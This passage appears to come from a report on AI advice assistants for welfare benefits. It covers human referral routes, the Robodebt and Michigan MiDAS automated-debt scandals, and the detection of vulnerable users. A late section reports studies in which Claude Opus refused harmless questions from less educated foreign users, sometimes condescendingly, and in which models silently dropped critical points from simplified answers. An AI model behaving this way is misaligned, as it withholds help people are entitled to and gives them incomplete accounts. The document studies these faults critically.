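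Even when an assistant can hand people over to a human, the handover may add little. Code for America's *Designing Chatbots That Improve the Experience of Accessing Benefits* describes a pilot with Wanda, the virtual assistant for New York State's WIC program, which provides food and other support to pregnant women, new mothers and young children. Nearly half of the people who used Wanda thought they were starting an application. The state and Code for America tried adding live chat so that people could get basic answers from Wanda and move to a human for anything more complicated.

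The staff who answered the chat worked for the state, but local agencies run WIC in New York and hold the case files, which state staff couldn't open. State staff could explain the rules, which Wanda could often do already, but an applicant who wanted to know what had happened to her application frequently had to contact her local agency anyway, after waiting for a human in the chat. In the formula from decision theory, the pilot had increased d, the burden of delay and effort, without much improving q, the chance that a referral ends in correct help.

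Code for America and the state dropped the live chat and worked on improving Wanda and the website instead. That was probably right for this program, although Code for America gives no figures for how many chats state staff resolved. Live chat could work much better at an agency whose staff can open and change the person's file, and it might have worked better in New York if Wanda had passed people to their local agency.

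Wanda's users also misunderstood what it was for, and better answers alone wouldn't fix that. Someone who mistakenly believes she has applied will wait for a decision that isn't coming. An assistant that can't take applications should tell users so before the conversation ends and link to where they can apply.

### Propel's trial with staff who made contact first

The American company Propel makes an app that more than five million people use each month to check their SNAP balance. Every month about 200,000 of them don't receive an expected deposit, most often because of a paperwork problem. *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits* (Guarino) describes two small trials of ways to help them.

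Both speed and the choice of remedy matter when benefits stop. A person who panics and applies again restarts a 30-day process. If she had only forgotten to sign a form or send a payslip, correcting that might have restored her benefits much sooner. In California, a household can have its benefits restored even if it sends its periodic report a month late.

The first trial gave about 1,300 Californians a fixed series of questions that led to the most likely cause and remedy. The second, in spring 2025, offered an AI chat nationwide and helped about 1,000 people. Of those offered the chat, 53% used it. When the chat detected that it couldn't help, it alerted Propel's staff, who contacted the person directly. In both trials, people with access to the help got their next deposit sooner than a randomly chosen control group, and more of them had their benefits restored within the same month. Guarino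 calls the gains modest and doesn't give their size.

The trial is better evidence than a satisfaction survey because it was randomised and measured food money, which is what people needed. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the human backup. The fixed questions in California also helped, and Guarino doesn't report how many people the chat tool passed to staff or what happened to them. To isolate the effect of staff, Propel would have needed a third group that had only the chat.

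The arrangement also depended on the tool detecting when it could not answer a question correctly. Nobody would have contacted a person who received a confident wrong answer.

Propel kept the trials small partly so that staff could handle these cases by hand. Whether it could do the same for everyone depends on how often users need a human. If 53% of the 200,000 people with a missed deposit used the chat and 5% of them needed a human, staff would have 5,300 cases a month. At 20 minutes each, that is about 1,770 hours of work, or 12 full-time staff. If 20% needed a human, it would take 47. The 5%, the 20% and the 20 minutes are guesses. A service with five million users can afford 12 people but might not be able to afford 47, so a needless escalation costs money even when the user doesn't have to queue.

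Propel's staff couldn't restore anybody's benefits, since only a state agency can do that, but they could work out what had gone wrong and tell the person what to send. That was often enough, so a human without access to the file can still be useful when the person has the crucial letter. State staff in New York could help less because many of their applicants wanted information that was only in the local agency's system.

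### Canada tested the humans as well

Most tests of advice assistants don't also test the staff people could ask instead. Canada's Auditor General, however, tested both the chatbot and the telephone agents of the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and pays some benefits.

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada (2025) placed 167 calls to the agency between February and May 2025 and asked general tax questions. Agents answered just over 54% of questions about business tax or benefits accurately, but only 17% of questions about individual tax. CJME (2025) reported that only a little over 30% of responses to the business and benefits questions were complete. If the calls were split evenly between the two groups, the margins of error would be about 11 points for the 54% and 8 for the 17%, so even the upper end of the range for individual tax would be only about 25%.

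The Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot, Charlie, was then rule-based and did not generate its own text. It gave correct information about a third of the time, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025). But the auditors had asked it only six questions and it got two right, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 78%.

Callers also struggled to reach an agent. *Canada Revenue Agency's contact centres* (2025), by the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, reports that callers waited 31 minutes on average and that 18% got through within 15 minutes. In June 2025, only 5% did. For a caller who has 15 minutes and a question about her own income tax, q is therefore roughly 0.18 × 0.17, or 0.03, and it rises only to 0.17 if she can wait all day.

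Under the simple formula, with q at 0.17, even a chatbot that is right a third of the time would do less expected harm than a referral. This is a good reason to fix the phone line but little reason to use such an inaccurate chatbot. The strongest reason for caution given earlier, that a wrong answer can do more damage than no answer, is much weaker here. Callers who got through usually received a wrong answer too, and they had more reason to believe it because it came from an official.

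The audit doesn't show that referrals to the agency are useless, however. The auditors asked general questions, which an assistant with good sources ought to handle itself. They didn't test whether agents could explain why a caller's own refund was late or correct an error in her file, where agents can do things that a public chatbot can't. In Canada, it would be sensible for the assistant to answer general questions and refer people mainly for matters in their own records.

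Some of the agents' errors may have occurred because the agency based less than 9% of their evaluation score on accuracy. An agency that wants its referrals to work could start by giving accuracy more weight.

The Canada Revenue Agency replaced the rule-based version of its chatbot, Charlie, with a generative one in November 2025. It expected the new version to draw on more than 18,000 web pages instead of 6,000, according to its hearing notes, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025). The agency puts the new chatbot's accuracy before release at about 90%, according to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025), but says it can't confirm accuracy in real use without reviewing every interaction. It is mistaken, because a random sample would be enough. If staff marked 400 randomly chosen answers and found 90% of them right, the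 true figure would probably be within three points of that. Those 400 answers would be a very small share of the more than 18 million questions Charlie has taken since it first launched.

### What each way out leaves the person to do

The pensioner who asked about his heating payment received a confident "no", with a suggestion to check and a link further down. An operator could have attached other things to that answer, some of which would have left him with much more work than others.

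| What comes with the answer | What he still has to do |
|---|---|
| A disclaimer | Suspect that the answer is wrong, guess which part, and find the rule |
| A link | Read the page, notice that total taxable income is what counts, and add up his own |
| A phone number | Ring during opening hours, wait, explain everything again, and judge whether the agent is right |
| A handover | Answer the adviser's questions, if one is on duty |
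| A call from staff | Pick up the phone |

A disclaimer takes the operator almost no effort to add and leaves the user with nearly all the work of checking the answer. A specific disclaimer is much better than "AI can make mistakes", which could appear under any answer. For example, "This is right only if your pension is your only taxable income" tells the user exactly what to check. A specific disclaimer belongs in the first line, where the user will see it and it can serve as a partial answer.

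Links suit people who are willing and able to read official guidance. Users in the GOV.UK pilots appreciated being able to check answers at the source, but this does not show that they opened the links, and people who struggle with official pages are among those most likely to prefer a chatbot. Users would have less to search for if the assistant linked to the exact paragraph and quoted the sentence that decides the answer.

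An assistant can also offer a link too soon. Kowalczyk, in *'Active listening' for chat interfaces*, reviewed 200 question-and-answer pairs from a RAG system connected to GOV.UK. When one person asked for the State Pension age, the system replied that it had no specific information and suggested an online checker. Kowalczyk's improved answer gives the age for most people, 66, explains that it is rising to 67 between 2026 and 2028, and then offers the checker, so the person learns something useful even without opening the link.

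A phone number is more useful when the queue is short. The Canadian auditors criticised the revenue agency for not telling callers their place in the queue, which made it hard to decide whether to wait, hang up or try something else. An assistant connected to the phone system could show the current wait beside the number and suggest a quieter time to call. It could also write out the question to ask. For the pensioner, the question would be which kinds of income count towards the £35,000.

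GOV.UK One Login, the account that people use to sign in to many UK government services, has some of the parts that a good handover to a human needs. Its contact page, *Contact GOV.UK One Login*, offers a digital assistant at all hours and live support staff from 8am to 8pm on weekdays. It also gives each person a reference code that helps staff see where the problem may be. The Government Digital Service's *Ringing in success with the GOV.UK One Login contact centre* (2024) describes a routing system that sends anybody who reports suspected fraud straight to a live agent.

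One Login staff deal mainly with sign-in problems, a narrower job than advising on benefits. A benefits handover would have to include the person's question, the assistant's answer and the missing fact, so that an official could correct or complete the answer. It would also have to reach the office that holds the person's file, as the Wanda pilot showed.

Outside office hours, the best substitute is probably a call from staff the next working day, as long as no deadline falls before then. This is closest to what Propel did, and the person doesn't have to queue. As designed, GOV.UK Chat couldn't arrange the call within the conversation, because its first check rejects any message that contains a phone number. A separate callback form would avoid this problem and keep the number from the language model. If the person agrees, the form could attach the conversation. It could also ask when they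 can talk and whether they have a deadline, so that staff call the most urgent cases first.

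## Inquiries into automated welfare decisions: Robodebt and Michigan

A call from staff helps only if the staff member can correct the software's mistake. Between July 2015 and November 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Australian government used an automated process to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people who had received benefits. Many of them found nobody who could correct the figure. Robodebt used no language model, and it imposed debts instead of giving advice. But a public inquiry and several court cases have produced a far more detailed record of its consequences than exists for any of the assistants described so far.

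### From a tax record to a debt

Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through Centrelink, had for years compared the earnings people declared to Centrelink with the earnings their employers reported to the tax office. Each year it selected the roughly 20,000 files with the largest differences. A compliance officer checked each file, contacted the person and, if that didn't explain the difference, required the employer to give more detail. The officer could raise a debt only after these steps.

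The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, examined what replaced these reviews. According to the overview of its report, which the legal blog barnoldlaw reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a letter told the person to go online and explain the difference between the two records. If she didn't reply, gave no acceptable explanation, or agreed with the employer's figure, the system divided that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given. If the result was more than she could earn on full benefit, the system calculated an overpayment and could add a 10% penalty. The department then took the money from her current benefits or tax refund, or sent debt collectors.

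Robodebt shifted the job of finding evidence from officials to the person alleged to owe the debt, who had to show that it didn't exist. This made it possible to plan 866,857 reviews with very few staff. After September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files it used to review in a year.

### How averaging created debts

Australian law based benefits on a person's actual earnings in each fortnight. Suppose a man earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses his job, and draws benefits for the other 13. He correctly declares no income while on benefits. His employer reports A$26,000 for the financial year, and the system divides this by 26 to get A$1,000 for every fortnight.

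To see the size of the debt, assume a simplified benefit of A$550 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150. On an income of A$1,000, the benefit due is

550 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$125

| Fortnights | Actual income | Averaged income | Benefit paid | Benefit due on averaged income | Apparent overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 13 | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | None | Not claimed | None |
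| 14 to 26 | None | A$1,000 | A$550 | A$125 | A$425 |

The apparent overpayment over 13 fortnights is A$5,525, or about A$6,078 with the penalty, although he owes nothing. If the employer had reported the dates he worked, all of his income would have fallen in the first 13 fortnights and no debt would have appeared. But employers were required to report only the financial year, not the exact dates.

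Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. Suppose a woman is on the same benefit all year, earns A$300 every second fortnight and declares none of it. She receives A$75 too much in each of those 13 fortnights, or A$975 in total. Her average income is A$150 a fortnight, the most she can earn before her benefit is reduced, so the calculation finds no debt.

The department had evidence before Robodebt began that averaging often produced inaccurate debts. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), an internal analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff reached by hand. That figure doesn't show how large the differences were or how many people owed nothing, but it was still a strong reason not to use averaging on its own.

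Averaging income is reasonable for someone with a steady wage. Before Robodebt, officials used it occasionally, usually with the person's agreement and other evidence that their income was regular. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, who advises the Australian government on major legal questions, similarly concluded that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a consistent income over exactly the period the employer reported. The department could have asked people whether they earned about the same every fortnight and looked further if they said no.

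### Treating silence as an answer

In May and June 2015 the department tested the process on 2,600 people, using staff because the online system wasn't ready. About 60% never responded, because some of the debts went back years and people had moved house, stopped checking their online government account, or assumed that their dealings with Centrelink were over. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the Royal Commission concluded that, at full scale, about 60% of reviews could be expected to end in debts that were probably inaccurate.

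The real figure was higher. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online version, had debts based on averaging.

Replying could also produce a false debt. The letter asked people to confirm their employer's name and how much they had earned in the stated period. The man with the A$26,000 would confirm the total because it was right, but nobody warned him that the department would then spread the money over the whole year. By law, his payments depended on his income each fortnight, not his annual total.

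Those who disputed the figure often couldn't prove their case. The department asked for details going back as far as five years, although it had told people on its website to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some people didn't want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits.

The department's public statistics showed little of this. The department said that about 80% of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 had led to a debt, and critics described the other 20% as the error rate. But the 80% included people who had never replied and whose debts came from income averaging, so neither figure measured how many debts were correct.

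### What happened when people looked for a human

The department deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters because its staff, who had studied "behavioural insights", wanted to push people towards the website. Officers also had instructions to send callers back to the website. One student in Canberra told The Canberra Times that he had spent hours on the phone to Centrelink and that nobody would listen.

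People who reached Centrelink staff faced further difficulties. In January 2017 a Centrelink worker reported that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already provided. Some errors would have been easy to spot in a file, such as wages that were sometimes counted twice because the system failed to match two versions of an employer's name. The Senate Community Affairs Committee's *Accountability and justice* (2022) describes a client with a brain injury who was told that nobody could override the computer on debts. The Royal Commission heard similar accounts. The New Daily's *Robodebt victims told to borrow to pay* (2022) reports that staff refused to help with inquiries and told people to borrow money or use a credit card.

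In the decision theory used earlier, q is the chance that a referral ends in correct help. For a disputed debt, it is roughly the chance of reaching an official multiplied by the chance that the official can and does correct the record. Suppose half of callers get through, and officials can correct one case in ten. Then q is 0.05. If the department hired enough staff to answer every call, q would rise only to 0.10. Giving the existing staff the power to correct nine cases in ten would raise it to 0.45. (These figures are invented, since nobody seems to have measured the real ones.)

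The department did adopt something like the first of these remedies. In February 2017 it added a manual step before the system calculated a debt by averaging. By 2018 it had accepted that most people needed to be able to phone someone, and it brought in workers from labour-hire companies. But averaging continued until November 2019, because the new staff were there to run the process and had no authority to abandon averaging.

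People had a better chance if they appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could overturn officials' decisions. Its members set aside a number of debts because an average did not prove what a person had earned in a particular fortnight. One such decision, on 8 March 2017, found this use of averaging unlawful. The department did not appeal. It followed the tribunal's directions in the individual cases but kept averaging other people's income. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, so others with the same problem had no easy way to find out that earlier appeals had succeeded.

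This changed only after two Federal Court cases in 2019. In the first, the department recalculated the woman's debt as zero, which avoided a ruling. It settled the second and agreed to a court declaration that averaged income data could not establish a debt.

### Vulnerable recipients

Centrelink staff could put a "vulnerability indicator" on a file to show that the person might need different treatment. The indicator protected people only if someone had recorded it and it was still on the file when a debt letter went out. In September 2015 the department learned that one man had anxiety and depression and had reported suicidal thoughts, but nobody put an indicator on his file. He later died by suicide after the department raised a debt against him, and the Royal Commission found that the department's review of his case should have identified the omission. By July 2017 the responsible minister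 knew of at least two suicides in which families considered the scheme a factor, but he did not order a comprehensive review.

Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes indicators that staff applied inconsistently or that lapsed. Even having an indicator did not guarantee protection. Osborne and Torre's *Morrison government was warned "robodebt" would cause harm, especially in Indigenous communities* (2023) reports that in 2018 social service providers criticised a government decision to bypass safeguards for vulnerable recipients.

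The Commission's recommendations address each of these failures:

- Staff should record anything likely to affect a person's ability to respond to a debt review, even if she isn't on a benefit that comes with duties such as looking for work.
- An indicator should never expire automatically. Staff should remove it only after the person, or evidence about her, confirms that the circumstance has ended.
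- Before starting a compliance program, the agency should work out which vulnerable people it will affect and how to deal with them, and should consult advocacy groups.
- People should be able to make contact online, in person or by telephone. Vulnerable people should have more face-to-face help, with more social workers and better ways of referring people to them.
- Where software makes decisions, people should have a clear route to a review and a plain explanation of how the process works. Independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms.

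It also suggested a body to audit automated decisions, and a telephone line for advocates who need to reach Centrelink on a client's behalf. In its *Government Response* (2023), the Australian Government accepted all 56 of the recommendations it counted, at least in principle. (The Commission's list has 57.)

The rule against automatic expiry would suit indicators for illness better than indicators for deadlines, which pass on a known date. The larger weakness of indicators is that they depend on what an agency already knows. Robodebt also harmed people who would have had no indicator under any system, such as those who could manage a normal claim but couldn't reconstruct five-year-old earnings on a website that kept failing. The New Daily reports that some people were so traumatised that they later refused to deal with Centrelink even when they were entitled to payments.

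### Refunds and settlements

Justice Beach (2026) gives the most recent official totals in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, where he approved the second settlement of a class action that began in November 2019.

| Item | Amount | People |
|---|---|---|
| Debts unlawfully asserted | At least A$1.763 billion | About 433,000 |
| Money recovered from them | About A$751 million | About 381,000 |
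| First settlement, 2021 | A$112 million | Those who had repaid money on averaged debts |
| Second settlement, June 2026 | Up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation | About 125,000, according to AAP News |

The government announced in 2020 that it would refund the debts it had collected and cancel the rest. The Royal Commission put the refunds at A$746 million, slightly below the court's figure for the money recovered. The first settlement covered interest and legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The second settlement became possible because the inquiry published documents suggesting that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, or hadn't cared whether it was.

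SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is close to the sum of the debts and the two settlements, so the total probably includes money the government was never owed. Refunds and settlements alone come to about A$1.4 billion, roughly half of which is people's own money returned to them.

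Under the new settlement, most people whose money the department took can choose a fixed A$1,750 without proving any loss. Those who choose an individual assessment may get much more, but must submit evidence. The court expected the fixed payments to finish by February 2027 and the assessed claims by the end of July 2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* gives the end of 2026 as the payment date, which seems too early for anyone with an assessed claim.

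Parliament passed a law in September 2026 to protect the payments, as OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records. According to AAP News, the law is meant to keep the compensation from being taxed or reducing anyone's benefits. The company that helped fund the litigation has appealed over its own payout, which the court had set at A$35 million (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

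The 125,000 people sharing the compensation are fewer than a third of the 433,000. Some of the others may not qualify, since people who never repaid anything must show that the debt caused them a loss. Everyone also had to register. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the agency sent notices by post, email, text message or online account in November 2025, and registration closed for good in May 2026. Getting compensation therefore depended on noticing and answering a message from the agency, which most people in the 2015 trial had not done.

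### Michigan's fraud questionnaires

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency similarly used people's failure to reply to accuse them of fraud. In October 2013 it introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which looked for conflicts between claimants' statements and employers' records. According to former claimants, whose description of the system a federal appeals court set out in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), MiDAS sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to the online account of anyone it flagged. Many of these accounts were dormant because their owners had found work and stopped claiming. If someone didn't answer within ten days, the system found that they had committed fraud.

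According to the same account, MiDAS also averaged income by spreading a person's earnings over a whole quarter, so somebody who worked in January and truthfully claimed benefits in March could seem to have concealed wages. The penalty for fraud could be four times the disputed benefit. On a claim of $2,000, a person could have to repay the $2,000 and owe another $8,000, plus interest.

The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 and reported the results in 2017. The system had made 40,195 of them by itself, and 85% of those were wrong. Staff had some part in the other 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong. Altogether, the agency had wrongly accused people of fraud in about 44,000 cases. The 93% error rate often cited for MiDAS comes from an earlier review of about 22,000 automated findings.

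Human involvement did not necessarily halve the error rate. Staff may have handled a different kind of case, perhaps one in which the claimant had replied and there was more evidence. Even with staff involved, the error rate was 44%, which is terrible for accusations of fraud, so involving an official clearly did not guarantee a fair decision.

The agency refunded about $21 million. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that claimants could sue the state for damages over due process violations. That October the state agreed to a $20 million settlement covering roughly 3,000 people.

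### Officials in the Dutch scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to score applications for childcare benefit, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the model treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and that officials received no explanation for high scores. Officials often demanded repayment of a whole year's benefit over a small fault, such as a missing signature. Until 2019, the highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law. The repayment demands ruined tens of thousands of families financially, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

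Unlike many people in the other two scandals, these parents had their cases reviewed by a human. The review didn't help them much, because officials couldn't see why the model had selected a family and because they were applying a rule that treated every fault as equally serious.

### What carries over to advice assistants

None of these error rates measures how often a chatbot is wrong, because the 95% and the 85% come from fixed rules applied to payroll records, and a language model makes different mistakes. The harm also arises differently, since the Australian government could take a person's tax refund whether or not she believed the debt was real, while bad advice does damage only if somebody acts on it.

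Robodebt was more an institutional failure than a technical one. The department's lawyers and officials had warnings from 2014 onwards, and the Royal Commission found that two departments misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies. A better confidence score will not stop an organisation that is determined to keep a bad system running.

An AI assistant can also make the mistake of acting without the decisive fact. Suppose the man in the worked example tells an assistant that he earned A$26,000 last year and was on benefits for half of it, then asks whether he was overpaid. If the assistant divides his income by 26 to estimate what he earned each fortnight, it will repeat Robodebt's error. This is a realistic danger, because models in the tests on incomplete cases often filled in a missing fact themselves. The assistant should ask which fortnights he worked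 in. If he doesn't reply, it can still tell him that he may owe nothing, and that his annual total isn't enough to tell whether he was overpaid.

A developer needs to check that each clarifying question asks for the fact in the form the rule uses. SNAP's 20-hour test, for example, uses a monthly average, so an assistant should average a person's hours. In Australia, averaging gave the wrong answer because the law assessed income by the fortnight. It also helps to tell the person why the assistant is asking. If the government had explained in the Robodebt letters that the dates mattered, more people would presumably have given them.

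Robodebt also bears on which human an assistant should refer people to. If an assistant had sent people with disputed debts to Centrelink's helpline in 2018, they would have reached staff who were using the same calculation. A community legal centre or the tribunal would have been much more useful, although either could have helped only a small share of the 433,000 people affected. When someone disputes an agency's decision, an assistant should explain how to get an independent review as well as give the agency's number. An agency may be reluctant to build this into its own assistant, which is a good reason for outside advice groups to check what the assistant tells people about appeals.

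Official sources would have misled an assistant too. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that Robodebt's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited that report for years afterwards. An assistant using RAG would probably have found these assurances and told people that their debts were valid. The tribunal decisions that contradicted the assurances were not public, so the assistant couldn't have retrieved them.

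The operator of an assistant can guard against this only by collecting evidence from outside the official guidance. It could ask advice charities and the agency's appeals staff to report every case in which a tribunal rejects a rule that the assistant relies on. After the first such report, a lawyer should check the rule, and until that check is finished the assistant should tell people that a tribunal has disagreed with the rule. It would also help if, as the Royal Commission recommended, significant first-level tribunal decisions on social security were published and the agencies brought them to the attention of senior officials.

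## Recognising vulnerable users and getting them to a person

Most advice assistants, unlike the officials behind Robodebt, have no file that could mark a person as vulnerable. A woman who asks whether she must report a cut in her hours may not mention that she has run out of food, struggles to read English or has to answer a letter by Friday. To get her to a human quickly, the operator has to either find these things out or offer everyone the same route.

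### Ways of finding out

| Method | Whom it misses | False alarms | Privacy cost | Risk of stigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person says so | People who are ashamed, afraid of the agency or unaware that it matters | Few | She chooses what to reveal, but it may stay in a log | Low if she volunteers it, higher if the assistant asks |
| Words that suggest a crisis or a deadline | People who hint, understate or write in another language | Many, because crises are rare | Software has to scan every message | An unrequested crisis number can offend |
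| Agency records | Anyone whose file is blank or out of date | People whose circumstances have improved | High, because she must identify herself | High, because a label follows her |
| A human option for everyone | Nobody at first, though some won't take it up | None, but people who could manage alone use staff time | Almost none | Lowest |

There seem to be no published figures on how often people tell an advice assistant about illness, debt or abuse. Some may find it easier to tell software than a person. Jo, Zhang and colleagues interviewed ten Americans who had dealt with SNAP, and one expected to feel "watched less" by an AI system (*AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, 2025). But Lizzie Cho, who runs a charity in west London, describes people who fear that what they type will affect their benefits (*Government launches new AI chatbot*, Big Issue). A woman might therefore tell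 a food bank's assistant that she is skipping meals but hide it from the benefits agency's assistant.

An assistant can avoid much of this by asking about practical needs, with questions such as "Do you have to reply by a certain date?" and "Would it be hard for you to phone?" The answers give the operator the information it needs to choose a referral route, and users don't have to disclose a diagnosis or say they are poor.

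Even a good detector of crisis words raises false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations come from people in crisis, and the software catches 80 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It raises 575 flags, of which 495 are false. If every flag starts a handover, staff will spend most of their time on people who didn't need one. False alarms do little harm if a flag only adds a line with the number of an emergency food service. The assistant could then ask whether the person wants to talk to somebody now, and hand over those who say yes.

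Charities have gone further here than the UK government's chatbot guidance. CAST's *Live chat and chatbot services*, safeguarding guidance for charities, lists a chatbot's failure to identify a concern among the main risks, and asks whether the chatbot can alert the organisation to one. It also warns that someone at risk of abuse may suffer more harm if another person sees or overhears them asking for help. Before arranging a callback, an assistant should therefore ask when it is safe to ring and whether staff may leave a message.

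Agency records would help most with needs that don't change from week to week, such as an interpreter or large print. The agency could pass the assistant an instruction ("offer a phone call") without the reason for it, which would limit the damage to privacy.

It is probably safest to offer everyone a human and use the other signals only to decide who gets one first. Someone whose signals are missed may then wait longer but can still reach a person. The offer also has to be available outside the assistant. According to Big Issue, GOV.UK Chat works only in English and only on phones with at least iOS 16 or Android 10, so a person with an old phone or little English may never see its messages about human help.

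### The same question from different people

A model may also answer differently when it picks up signs of a user's vulnerability, even if nobody asked it to look for them. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 1,817 multiple-choice questions, 1,000 on school science and 817 on common misconceptions. They put a short biography of the user before each question, varying the user's education, level of English and country of origin, and compared the results with those for the question alone.

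One comparison used pairs of biographies, some of an American and some of an Iranian, in which the two biographies in each pair differed only in the person's education. The table shows the share of science questions each model answered correctly.

| User described | Claude Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 95.6% | 96.2% | 88.7% |
| American, more educated | 94.1% | 95.4% | 67.4% |
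| Iranian, more educated | 94.8% | 96.0% | 77.0% |
| American, less educated | 91.7% | 96.2% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, less educated | 69.3% | 95.4% | 66.0% |

Claude Opus scored 26 points lower when the user was both Iranian and less educated. GPT-4's score hardly changed in this test, but in another part of the study all three models did significantly worse on the misconceptions for users with less education or weaker English. Llama 3's result is harder to interpret because it did almost as badly for the educated American as for the less educated Iranian. Including any biography may have lowered its score.

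Claude lost some points by refusing, because a refusal counted as a failure to answer correctly. Across the experiments, it refused 3.6% of questions with no biography, 3.0% from less educated Americans and 3.8% from educated foreigners, but 10.9% from less educated foreigners. An operator that tested low education and foreign nationality only separately would have missed the higher refusal rate for users with both.

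A cautious assistant can refuse the people its caution is meant to protect. In one refusal, the model wrote that the question seemed too technical for someone from a small village and added, "I would not want to guess and possibly mislead you." It answered the same question correctly for other people. When another user with little schooling asked on which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, the model replied that this was a matter for a doctor. It could answer this textbook question, but it treated his background as a reason for caution and gave him a referral he didn't need. The researchers also judged about 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users to be condescending or mocking, compared with under 1% for educated users.

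The biographies were caricatures, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues accept that this may have exaggerated the results. In one, a Russian called Alexei says that book learning is "not my strong". People also seldom introduce themselves before asking a science question, but they do give personal details when they ask about benefits, because the rules depend on income, household and immigration status. A developer therefore can't solve the problem by having the assistant ignore those details.

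### Do newer models still do this?

No published study seems to have repeated the experiment on current models, but several newer tests cover parts of it. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) gave models different personas and counted false refusals, meaning refusals of harmless requests. The choice of model affected these refusals most, followed by the task and then the persona. Newer model families mostly refused less than older ones, although newer versions of Google's Gemma refused more.

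Outright refusals are now rare in at least one related field, medical question answering. *HealMed* (2026) tested four commercial models on medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o had the highest overall refusal rate, at 0.44%. It refused none of the 400 questions in English and eight of the 400 (2%) in Zulu.

Accuracy may be the larger concern. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, rewrote standard English prompts in eight varieties of second-language English and added typos. The two together generally lowered performance more than either alone, most clearly on questions with fixed answers. A test of benefits questions written by policy experts in standard English will therefore tend to overstate how well the assistant serves people who make typos in a second or third language.

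Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, looked for a subtler fault, true answers that leave out something important. He gave five models 100 everyday decisions on topics such as money, health and law, along with saved notes about the user, and two judge models checked whether each answer contained the critical points. With neutral notes, 4% to 16% of answers missed at least one critical point. When the notes described someone who got anxious about detailed information and was "not good with numbers", the rate rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Haiku 5.5. The rises for GLM-5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna were smaller and could be due to chance.

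A note that the user preferred short, simple answers did more harm. Gemini's rate rose from 16% to 64% and Haiku's from 4% to 14%, and between 78% and 96% of the answers with gaps gave no sign that anything was missing. A charity could easily save such a note out of kindness to a client who finds forms stressful, and the assistant may then leave the deadline out of its shorter answers.

Cahyono tried two remedies on a user who asked the model to keep it simple and whose notes said she was anxious and preferred brevity. The first, an instruction never to drop important information and to admit when details were left out, cut the share of answers with unacknowledged omissions to between 2% and 8%. But much of the content was still missing, and 58% of Gemini's answers lacked a critical point, down from 68%. The second remedy had the model list what the user must know before simplifying anything,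 using her facts and question but not the notes on her personality. This restored more of the content in four of the five models. An advice service could likewise list the deadline, the required action and the exceptions before adjusting the reading level.

### Trust in software and in caseworkers

Trust affects whether people take up a referral and whether they check an answer. Jo and colleagues interviewed ten people recruited from a Reddit forum about food stamps, each of whom had received at least one rejection. The interviewees discussed their experience with caseworkers, read a simulated rejection letter, and asked questions of a chatbot that the researchers had built on GPT-4o and Indiana's policy manual.

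The interviewees had met very different caseworkers. One had no lease to prove his housing costs, and his caseworker suggested another document that would do. Another said a caseworker had lied in the file about the applicant's earnings. That applicant thought an AI system would at least be neutral, but still preferred to get information from caseworkers because they had experience. Hostile or suspicious officials made people feel like criminals and left them less willing to disclose their finances, so a referral can fail even after the person reaches a caseworker.

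Several people valued the chatbot because, as one said, "I don't have to sit on the phone for an hour on hold." Some thought software could handle routine facts such as income and household size, but wanted a human at the interview, where they might need to explain something painful. People disagreed about whom to trust with their data. One felt safer with a university or a local food bank than with the state, while another looked for a government web address.

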